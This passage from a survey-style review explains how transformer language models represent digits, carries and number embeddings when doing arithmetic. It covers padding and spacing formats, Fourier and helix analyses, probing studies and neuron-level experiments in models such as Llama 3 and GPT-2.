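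The combination worked less well when the training data included longer factors. A model trained on factors of up to 15 digits was nearly perfect up to 12 digits and 84 percent accurate for two 15-digit factors. When trained on factors of up to 20 digits, the model got only 12 percent of the products of four-digit and five-digit numbers right. Shen and colleagues did not tune the training settings, so the format may allow better results than these.

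Format also could not make up for a poor mix of training examples. When the factors had up to ten digits and all lengths were equally common, padding and reversal gave 100 percent accuracy on 6 × 6-digit products. Accuracy fell to 1 percent when one-digit factors were only a fifth as common as each other length. The model apparently needed many easy products to learn the hard ones.

*Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) notes that Shen and colleagues chose the reversed order heuristically, because carries run from low to high digits. Their experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether the model calculates in that order internally.

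#### Shorter numbers in a fixed layout

Padding can also help with numbers shorter than those in training. Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer model with learned absolute position encoding on sums whose larger operand had exactly four digits. The model scored 100 percent on sums of one-, two- and three-digit numbers and 0 percent on sums of numbers longer than those in training. The answers had a fixed width, with zeros in the unused places, and the researchers' analysis also treats the unused places of the operands as zeros.

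On longer numbers, the model made errors because it ignored every operand digit above the thousands place. For 91234+15678, it would add 1234 and 5678 and answer 6912. Its answers matched this rule 100 percent of the time for numbers of up to nine digits. The higher places had always held zeros in training, so the model had learned only what to do in the places that varied.

Song and Zhong's models scored far lower on short numbers. We would expect higher scores if Song and Zhong had padded their numbers with leading zeros. The low scores are only weak evidence that they used a different layout, because the models also differed in size and training data.

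Shintani showed, by adding extra zeros, that padding stops helping when the width changes. Neither Shen nor Xu, nor their colleagues, examined embeddings, but padding would make a position component easier to interpret because each position would hold digits of only one place value.

### Spaces between characters

Random spaces between characters can make a digit's position less predictable. Shen and colleagues tried this with pretrained GPT-2 models that wrote out each column of an addition before giving the answer. The training numbers had two to ten digits. On 11-digit numbers, accuracy was zero in the ordinary format and 99 percent with random spaces, but at 12 digits the accuracy with random spaces was only 9 percent. They think the spaces helped because the model could no longer retrieve a digit from a fixed position and had to use other cues.

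Putting random gaps between the numbers in addition problems also helped a model apply what it learned from them to sums in dialogues. The training data combined these problems with dialogues that contained few large sums. The model correctly answered 12 percent of five-digit sums in dialogues when the separate problems had a fixed layout, and 82 percent when they had random gaps. The format with random gaps also left out the plus and equals signs, so spacing may not account for the whole gain.

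Padding makes a digit's position a reliable guide to its place value, which helps as long as the layout stays the same. Random spaces help when the layout changes because they make position unreliable. Shen and colleagues again measured only accuracy.

#### A separate position for each prediction

Spaces at regular intervals can help for a different reason. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small models to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. The models had six layers, 256 entries per embedding and rotary position encoding. Every operand had four digits and every answer eight, with leading zeros where necessary and the highest digit first. The only difference between the formats was a space token between neighbouring digits:

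- compact: 0123\*0456=00056088
- spaced: the same string with a space between neighbouring characters, so that the answer reads 0 0 0 5 6 0 8 8

Three models trained on the spaced format answered 89, 80 and 78 percent of new problems correctly. The one model trained on the compact format answered 1 percent correctly.

A model predicts each token from the embedding at the position before it. In the compact answer, the embedding at the 5 has to represent both the 5 and the information needed to predict the 6. In the spaced answer, the model predicts the 6 from the embedding at the space between them, which doesn't also have to represent a digit. Satariyan and colleagues call this space the prediction slot and suggest that it makes the carry easier to compute. Shen and colleagues also wrote a space before every digit, but GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins a space to the digit after it, so those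 spaces would not have added separate slots.

The spaced models learned the highest and lowest digits of the answer first and the two middle digits last. The compact model never became accurate on the middle digits. Each outermost digit depends directly on only one pair of operand digits, while the thousands digit depends on four pairs and on larger carries. Zhao and colleagues found that a model multiplying long numbers by a single digit also learned from both ends. The low end is easier in multiplication than in addition because one operand digit can be informative by itself. For example, if a factor ends in 0, so does the product.

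#### The carry on a ring

Satariyan and colleagues then examined the embeddings at the prediction slots. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the digit products in column $c$, counted from the right and starting at 0, and let $\gamma_c$ be the carry into that column. The answer digit and the next carry are

$$d_c = (S_c + \gamma_c) \bmod 10, \qquad \gamma_{c+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{S_c + \gamma_c}{10} \right\rfloor$$

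In 123×456, the thousands column contains 1×5+2×4=13 and receives a carry of 3. The total is 16, so the model writes 6 and carries 1. Carries can be much larger than in addition, and reached 30 in the study's data.

The embeddings at the thousands slot were collected from many problems and reduced to two dimensions. After the fourth layer, the points formed a ring, ordered by the size of the carry. Problems without carries covered only a short arc, while problems with many carries filled most of the ring. After the last layer, the points were grouped by the digit the model was about to write and no longer followed the carry.

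A ring can appear in a plot even if the model doesn't use it, so the causal test was to copy the embedding at one slot from one problem into another, a method called activation patching. The two problems had different carries into the thousands column but nearly always the same sum $S_c$. If the model uses the copied information, the digit it predicts should change to match the new carry. For example, if $S_c$ is 13, replacing a carry of 3 with 5 should change the digit from 6 to 8.

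For carries of 5 and 10, copying the embedding produced the predicted digit in 46 percent of cases after the third layer, 67 percent after the fourth and 84 percent after the fifth. Copying embeddings from other positions at these layers had almost no effect. Copying after the last layer would prove little, because the embedding there determines the output by itself. In another test with two models and several pairs of carries, the digit shifted by exactly the difference between the carries in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

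The route was less direct in other columns. The carry into the ten-thousands column first affected the slot for the next higher digit, which comes earlier in the string. Part of the effect later moved to the column's own slot. Most of the remaining errors were in the middle digits, and they were almost always off by one, as a small error in the carry would produce.

The test does not show exactly what the slot contains, because the paired problems had the same column sum, so copying the carry $\gamma_c$ would have the same effect as copying the total $S_c + \gamma_c$. It is also uncertain why the spaces help. They provide free slots, but they also add positions where the model can compute, and they appear in the operands as well as the answer. Satariyan and colleagues propose placing them only in the operands or only in the answer. They had only one compact model and did not examine its embeddings,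 so the ring shows how a successful model represents carries but not what the unsuccessful one lacked.

#### What an average over positions would miss

Song and Zhong's position component could not have revealed this ring, because it averages over problems, and the carry at a given slot differs from problem to problem. Averaging points from all around a ring gives a point near its centre, which loses the order of the carries. The information about the carry is mainly in the interaction component.

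Regular spaces could make the position component less smooth. In the spaced format, digits and spaces alternate at fixed positions, so the average embeddings may alternate too, which would lower the low-frequency share. Satariyan and colleagues did not compute a Gram matrix, but computing one for their models would be a useful test of Song and Zhong's hypothesis, because the format that made multiplication learnable might also produce the less smooth matrix.

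## How tokenization shapes the periodic structure of number embeddings

We can learn little about how a model represents a particular number from the average embedding at a position, because different problems put different numbers there. We can instead sort embeddings by the value of the number. This is easiest in models with a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, such as Llama 3. The token embeddings of these numbers form an ordered list of 1,000 vectors, and a Fourier transform splits the list into periodic components, which are patterns that repeat at regular intervals.

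A model that tokenizes numbers digit by digit has only ten number embeddings, one for each digit. Researchers study multi-digit numbers in such a model using later layers, where the embedding at the last digit can also contain information about the digits before it.

### A Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 999

Let $e(n)$ be the token embedding of the number $n$, and let $N=1000$. The discrete Fourier transform is

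$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n), \qquad \nu = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \tfrac{2}{N}, \dots$$

The frequency $\nu$ is the number of cycles per step along the number line, so the period is $1/\nu$. The factor $\exp(-2\pi i \nu n)$ is the point on the unit circle reached after $\nu n$ clockwise turns. If the vector $F_\nu$ is much longer than those at neighbouring frequencies, the spectrum has a peak at $\nu$.

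For period 10, the number 7 corresponds to seven tenths of a turn. The number 17 goes one full turn further and reaches the same point, as do 27 and 37. The factor therefore depends only on the last digit, and we can group the sum accordingly:

$$F_{1/10} = \sqrt{10}\, \sum_{r=0}^{9} \mu_r \exp(-2\pi i r/10)$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the average embedding of the 100 numbers that end in $r$. If all ten averages were equal, the ten evenly spaced points would cancel and the sum would be zero. A peak at period 10 therefore means that the average embedding depends on the last digit.

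A pattern that repeats every ten numbers need not be a single pure wave. In general it combines waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Adding up their power gives a simple result for any period $T$ that divides $N$:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell/T} \rVert^2 = \frac{N}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all numbers. The differences $\mu_r - \mu$ are the counterpart of position components, with remainders in place of positions.

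### Periodic components in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and a single token for each number up to 520. After fine-tuning on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", it answered 99.74 percent of new questions correctly. Both its number embeddings and the scores its layers gave to possible answers had peaks at periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2.

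A wave with a period of several hundred can give the rough size of an answer, and a wave with period 2 can show whether the answer is even or odd. To test whether the model uses both kinds, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the outputs of its layers. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed from | Long waves | Short waves |
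|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward networks | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the feed-forward networks, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6. The model apparently estimates the size of the sum mainly in its feed-forward networks and uses attention to get the exact last digit.

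The same network trained from scratch on addition alone reached only 94.44 percent accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors, and its number embeddings had no such peaks. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 53.95 percent. With frozen pretrained token embeddings, it reached 100 percent in all five runs. The pretrained embeddings therefore made the task much easier to learn, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of their periodic components, because the model received the complete embeddings.

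#### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the periodic components with a straight line. They modelled the embedding of a number $a$ as a generalized helix:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. Addition then becomes rotation, as on a clock. In 38+45, the last digits correspond to eight tenths and five tenths of a turn. Together they make thirteen tenths, which is the same point as three tenths, so the answer ends in 3. On the circle with period 100, the two rotations add up to 83 hundredths, which gives the whole answer.

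To test whether models use this helical structure, researchers ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's embedding with the fitted helix's value for the original number, $a$. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real embedding and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect. But when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x-a=0$, the helix did worse than the nine main directions of the embeddings, so number embeddings probably contain further structure.

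#### The same structure with different tokens

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, compared Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number up to 999, with Mistral 7B, which uses one token per digit. For each decimal place, they trained a probe to map the embedding at a number's last token to a point on a circle with ten digits. From the fourth layer on, the probes recovered every digit of a new number in 91 percent of cases for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral. Decoding the whole value from a single circle was correct less than 1 percent of the time.

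They also tried to change digits by moving Llama's embedding of a number to the opposite side of a circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model produced the exact intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. This is far above chance, but the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

After pretraining on text, both models represented decimal digits despite their different tokens. Other studies found the periodic pattern in more models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from sine and cosine waves that recovered the exact value of nearly every number token in most of the models they tested. OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings barely showed the pattern, but it got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so a model can evidently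 add well without it.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the strongest frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models. All eight had the same top 63 frequencies for numbers, but not for random word pieces. This agreement could mean that the models had all discovered something about arithmetic, or it could come from their training text.

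### A peak is not enough

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they checked, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. They then counted how often each number token occurs in a training corpus. The 1,000 frequencies had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 207.

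They therefore distinguished a peak in the spectrum from a stricter property, that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on embeddings) can read a number's remainder after division by $T$. For $T=10$, the remainder is the last digit. They proved that power at period $T$ is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work.

Necessity follows from the formula for $\Phi_T$. If $\Phi_{10}$ is zero, the ten averages are equal, and logistic regression, the type of probe used in most of the study, can do no better than guess. The theorem extends this claim to every linear classifier, which is slightly too strong. For example, suppose 0 and 2 have the embeddings −1 and 1, while 1 and 3 both have the embedding 0. The even and odd averages are equal, but the rule "even if above 0.5" classifies three of the four numbers correctly.

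#### The counterexample

To show that power is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues write each number as $n = mT + r$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ the number of complete blocks of $T$. For $T=10$, the number 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$. They then give each number an embedding with a single entry:

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, numbers ending in 2 have values between 10 and 12.97, those ending in 3 have values between 15 and 17.97, and so on. Nine cut-offs separate all ten last digits.

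If $B=5$ and $A$ is unchanged, the numbers 9, 18, 27 and so on up to 90 all have the embedding 45, although they end in ten different digits. The 1,000 numbers share only 109 distinct values, so any classifier, linear or not, gets at most 109 right, or 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The power at period 10 is the same in both cases. For every last digit, $m$ takes the same values from 0 to 99, so $Bm$ adds the same amount to all ten averages and does not change the differences between them.

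The proof uses an even larger $B$, so that the blocks do not overlap and the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over along the line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into at most ten intervals, and within each interval all ten digits are about equally common. Its accuracy is at most

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{T-1}{N}$$

which is again 10.9 percent for 1,000 numbers and approaches 10 percent for longer lists. Multiplying $A$ and $B$ by the same factor makes the power as large as we like without helping the classifier.

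The two terms share one dimension. If $A$ and $B$ were instead vectors on independent axes, as a web summary by Fu and colleagues describes them, a probe could ignore the $B$ axis and read every last digit.

#### Direction matters

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the last digits separate well. Let $S_B$ describe the spread of the averages $\mu_r$ around $\mu$, and $S_W$ the spread of the numbers around the average for their own remainder. The best direction $v$ achieves the ratio

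$$\lambda = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}, \qquad \frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \le \lambda \le \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)$ and $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ are the spread in the widest and narrowest directions. If numbers with the same last digit vary much more in some directions than in others, these limits are far apart. A large $\Phi_T$ is then of little use if the averages differ mainly in the directions with the widest spread.

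The spectrum cannot show this because it sums power over all dimensions. Similarly, Song and Zhong's low-frequency share does not show whether an attention head could read a position from the embeddings, because it summarizes cosines, which also combine all dimensions.

### The same peaks in a transformer and an LSTM

To see whether peaks and readable digits come apart in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer. Another was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

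$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

The transformer scored 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10, which correspond to accuracies of about 98 and 87 percent. The LSTM stayed at chance for both. Its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but its best ratio $\lambda$ was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw token frequencies, which suggests that its number embeddings encode little more than how common each number is.

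The LSTM did no better with 4 layers than with 12, so depth was not the problem. With residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, its score rose to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10, and the spread among numbers with the same last digit became much less lopsided. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored nearly as well as the transformer.

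The choice of optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights in training, also affected the scores. The transformer scored 85.4 at period 10 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2 scored slightly better with AdamW.

#### What models learn from text

With the transformer and optimizer held fixed, removing different kinds of information from the training text left the peaks in the model's spectrum nearly unchanged in every case. The probe scores, however, differed widely.

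| Change in training | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers within reach of one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers within reach of one another | 53.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Each number isolated from all others | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
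| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | chance |

The last row shows that frequencies alone produce peaks but not readable digits. The other rows show that models learn last digits from several sources. A model trained without two numbers together still scores 45, so the surrounding words must carry information about the digits. Nearby numbers add more information, raising the score to 77.2 with up to eight.

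This gradual decline fits *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), which attributes regular arrangements of embeddings to symmetries in how often pairs of words occur together. The arrangements in the study survived even substantial disruptions to these statistics, because they depend on many words at once.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their models on addition with six- and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on normal text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. Readable digits may explain the difference, but training on random numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text.

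In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, the probe scores at periods 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Remainders after division by 3 or 7 were mostly unreadable in the smaller models, as we would expect if the periodic structure came from decimal notation. But Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 at period 3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 at period 7, so large models must pick up these remainders in some other way.

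### Training on addition alone

A model can also learn readable digits from arithmetic alone, but whether it does depends on how the numbers are tokenized. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on two kinds of addition, with two optimizers and two random seeds each.

When the operands had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into tokens of up to three digits, and both Muon and AdamW produced sharp spectral peaks and near-perfect probe scores at periods 2, 5 and 10. When both operands and the sum were at most 999, each was a single token. The spectrum then varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probe scores stayed near chance. With Muon, the peaks were at frequencies unrelated to decimal digits. With AdamW, one of the two runs suddenly began to solve new sums after about 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, but the other never did.

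#### Why each output token is a sum modulo 1000

Consider 123,456+200,789=324,245. With three-digit tokens, the model works with two blocks:

| Block | Operand tokens | Carry in | Total | Output token | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 456 and 789 | 0 | 1,245 | 245 | 1 |
| Upper | 123 and 200 | 1 | 324 | 324 | 0 |

The lower block adds up to 1,245, but the output token can only hold 245. The remaining 1,000 becomes a carry into the upper block. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the operand tokens in block $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the carry into it, the output token is

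$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

Six-digit numbers split into the same blocks whether the split starts from the left or the right. Operands of other lengths may not line up as well, which can cause additional errors.

The tokens 0 to 999 therefore behave like points on a circle. Adding 1 to 999 in the lower block gives 000, just as adding 1 to 456 gives 457. A wave fits on this circle only if it returns to its starting point after 1,000 steps. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit because these numbers divide 1,000 evenly, but a wave with a period of 7 does not.

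This affects the token embeddings directly because the models used the same table to read tokens and to score possible outputs. The score of an output token is the dot product of its embedding and the model's final vector. In the example, the digits 6 and 9 are enough to show that the lower token ends in 5. If all tokens ending in 5 share a direction, the model can raise their scores together and use other directions to select 245 from among them.

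Single-token sums have no such wrap-around because no total exceeds 999. The training problems are equally correct modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so they don't favor periods that divide 1,000. This may also explain why GPT-2-XL developed no peaks when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch, since all of their sums were also single tokens.

However, the two kinds of addition differ in more than their tokens. There are only about 500,000 single-token problems, and the models saw each of them roughly 1,000 times. A more direct experiment used six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. The model learned the peaks and the readable digits with three-digit tokens, but learned neither with tokens of up to six digits, which made most numbers single tokens. This comparison is also imperfect, because a vocabulary with a token for every six-digit number has about a million number tokens, and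 the model sees each of them far less often.

### Other number bases

If the wrap-around determines the periods, changing the number base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probe scores were perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10 for the base-10 model and at periods 3, 5 and 15 for the base-15 model. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and probe scores stayed at chance.

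They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 3 and 5 have no common factor, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together determine the remainder after division by 15. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. A model can therefore split addition modulo 15 into two smaller, independent problems. The same split works for 10 (2×5) but not for 16 (2×2×2×2).

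The results for bases 10 and 15 show that the periods come from the notation. Base 16 is harder to explain. The parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the operand digits and the carry, in base 16 as in base 10. A wave with period 2 also fits the wrap-around in base 16, so by the earlier argument we would expect at least some readable structure at that period. The theorem explains why the full problem does not split into independent parts, but not why the model failed to learn parity.

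### Input tokens or output tokens?

Each of these experiments used the same tokenizer for the operands and the answers. Baeumel and colleagues separately varied how operands and answers were tokenized. They trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition with reversed digits, using either one token per digit or one token per number on each side of the equals sign. They then trained linear probes to read the digits of the answer from the embedding at the equals sign, before the model had generated any output.

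| Input tokens | Output tokens | Correct answers | Answer digits readable at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | units |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% | units |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9% | all three |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% | all three, units least clearly |

Which digits could be read at the equals sign depended on the model's output tokens. A model that writes 578 as one token needs all three digits there, whereas one that writes a digit at a time needs only the units digit, and the other two could be read only at near-chance accuracy. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' explanation that the need to choose the output token shapes the embeddings.

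The two studies seem to disagree about whole-number tokens because they probed different embeddings. Fu and colleagues probed the token embeddings, tested the probe on numbers it had not seen, and could not read the last digit after single-token training. Baeumel and colleagues probed the embedding from which the model produces the answer. That embedding can identify the number 578 even if the token embeddings of 578 and 568 have nothing in common.

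The accuracies support the output explanation less clearly than the course of training does. Over ten seeds, models with the same output tokens behaved alike during training. The accuracies come from the five best checkpoints of each type, and the two mixed designs are practically tied. Only the model with whole numbers for both input and output is clearly worse.

Input tokens also mattered in plain order, where the model must work out something about the lower digits before it writes the hundreds digit. In the model with digits as both input and output, the probe's accuracy for the tens digit rose from 11 percent in reversed order to 29 percent in plain order. In the model with whole numbers as input and digits as output, it rose from 12 to 69 percent. Both models wrote their answers one digit at a time, so the gap between 29 and 69 percent must come from the input tokens.

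## Digit places and carries in large language models

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, where numbers vary in length and position. Researchers have compared embeddings or neurons across sums that share a units digit, a total or a carry, and have found representations of digit places and carries in the middle and late layers of several pretrained models. The evidence is stronger for digit places than for carries.

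### Separate neurons for each place

Models such as Llama 3 write a three-digit answer as one token, so they must have all three digits ready at the equals sign. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) asked whether different neurons (individual units of a layer's feed-forward network) supply different digits.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries and recorded the activity of its neurons. The sums 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all have 7+1 in the units column. A neuron that responds similarly to these three sums, and differently to sums with other units digits, probably helps to produce the units digit. For each column, the researchers scored how well each neuron's activity distinguished the digit pairs and kept the neurons that scored above a threshold. This gave three groups of neurons, one each for units, tens and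 hundreds. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, and the groups overlapped little.

The scores show only a correlation, so the researchers also moved activity from one problem to another. While the model worked on 347+231=578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261+512=773. If these neurons supply only the units digit, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often the model switched to the expected answer in 200 pairs of problems.

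| Model | Units replaced | Tens replaced | Hundreds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

A random change would almost never produce exactly the expected number, so the groups do influence their own digits. The rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold that worked best for each group. The replacement also had unintended effects. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units activity lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Of these, 31 went to the expected answer, 18 to other mixtures of the two answers, and 30 to numbers that were not a mixture of the two.

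In contrast, Gemma 2 9B writes one digit per token, and before it wrote the first digit, most neurons in its last layers tracked the hundreds. A smaller group tracked the tens for a few layers, and none tracked the units. This agrees with the results from the small models, where the output tokens determined which digits a probe could read at the equals sign.

None of these sums involved a carry. To test whether the units neurons also pass on a carry, Baeumel and colleagues took the units activity from 347+415=762, where 7+5=12, and again inserted it into 347+231=578. If they did, the answer would become 582, and otherwise 572. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. Likewise, inserting the tens activity from 347+482=829 made the model favour 528, the answer without the carry, over 628.

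Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. But the tens neurons might also compute the carry themselves. The embedding at the equals sign still contained the original units digits, 7 and 1, and neurons that used those digits would have computed no carry. The selection method also used only sums without carries, so it could not identify a neuron that responds only to a carry.

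### Adding on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, found a more compact mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. The study tested the model on plain sums of numbers up to 100 and on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To answer that question, the model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February, even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could have answered by moving around it.

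To find where the model does the addition, the researchers searched each layer for a few directions that contain one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then copied that part of the embedding from one question to another. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. For months, weekdays and hours, copying either input worked in more than 95 percent of cases just before the feed-forward network of layer 18. Just after it, copying the month worked far less often, but copying the result worked. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs at that point.

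If months and numbers share this step, the result of 6+8 should also work in a question about months. When the researchers copied that result into such a question, the model answered February. Such transfers succeeded at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

The reverse transfer, from months questions to plain addition, is more informative because a sum such as 14 can't be a month. When the researchers copied the result of "six months after August" (8 + 6) into a plain addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all months questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Even for months questions that the model got wrong, the copied result gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time, so many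 of those errors must arise when the model converts the sum back to a month.

#### One sum, several remainders

The addition relies on the periodic components of number embeddings, each of which places a number on a circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6+8 to explain how the model adds on each circle separately:

| Period of the circle | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Their sum becomes |
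|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Addition on the circle with period 100 needs no separate carry. Adding 4 to 18 gives 22 directly, even though the units column produces a carry. This circle would be enough for any sum below 100 if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only a hundredth of a turn apart, so the circles with smaller periods help to distinguish them. When the researchers switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

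Most of this computation in layer 18 happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total. Without them, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers instead switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86 percent.

This is far fewer than the 60 percent of neurons in the digit groups of Llama 3 8B, a closely related model. But Baeumel and colleagues counted every neuron whose activity clearly varied with the digits, whereas Feucht and colleagues counted only neurons in a single layer that write strongly into the directions containing the answer. The two descriptions may also overlap, because a neuron that follows the circle with period 10 would probably also count as a units neuron.

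In a direct test of the circles, the researchers could move the sum to a new value and change the month in the answer, but only after enlarging the circles to about ten times their normal size. For this reason, Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The account also covers only one model, which has a single token for each of these numbers.

#### Working out what to add from examples

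In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five examples of an addition rule, such as 5→12 and 20→27, followed by a new number. The prompt did not state the number to add, so the model had to infer it, in this case 7. For rules from "add 1" to "add 30", the model was right 87 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues averaged the output of each attention head over 100 prompts with the same rule. Such an average is like a position component, but for a rule instead of a position. When they added the averages from only three of the model's 1,024 heads to prompts without examples, the model reached 79 percent accuracy. In the normal prompts with five examples, replacing the output of these three heads with its mean over all rules reduced accuracy from 87 to 43 percent. Doing the same to other sets of three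 heads barely changed accuracy.

For each head, six directions accounted for 97 percent of the variation between rules. Four followed waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 and represented the units digit of the number to add. When the researchers kept only these four in one head's average, the units digit of the answer was usually right even if the rest was wrong. Removing them caused errors in the units digit. The other two represented the rough size of the number, with periods of 25 and 50. These longer periods are less certain because the numbers to add stop at 30. A wave with period 50 completes little more than half a cycle in that range, so other smooth curves might fit equally well.

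The match was weaker in Qwen 2.5 7B, which reads numbers digit by digit. Its three best heads gave 29 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for normal prompts. One head followed the same waves, but the other two behaved differently for the ranges 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30, with jumps between them. Hu and colleagues suspect that the single-digit tokens cause these jumps. In both models, the heads supply the number to add rather than the sum, so the experiment does not show how the models handle carries.

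### Estimating a carry before it exists

A model that writes a sum one digit at a time from left to right needs each carry before it has written the lower digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Shape of Addition*, testing Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

In 123+392+136=651, the digits in the tens column add up to 2+9+3=14, which Wen and colleagues call the raw sum. The units column adds up to 11, so 1 carries into the tens column. That makes the tens total 15, which gives the digit 5 and a carry of 1 into the hundreds. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so a raw sum of 14 can give the digit 4, 5 or 6.

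The researchers plotted the last layer's embeddings from just before the model wrote the fifth digit in two dimensions. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Inside each cluster, the points were grouped by the incoming carry. Points with the same last digit in the raw sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. For a raw sum ending in 4, the path runs from the cluster for 4 (no carry) through the cluster for 5 (a carry of 1) to the cluster for 6 (a carry of 2). Most points for wrong answers lay on these paths, between clusters.

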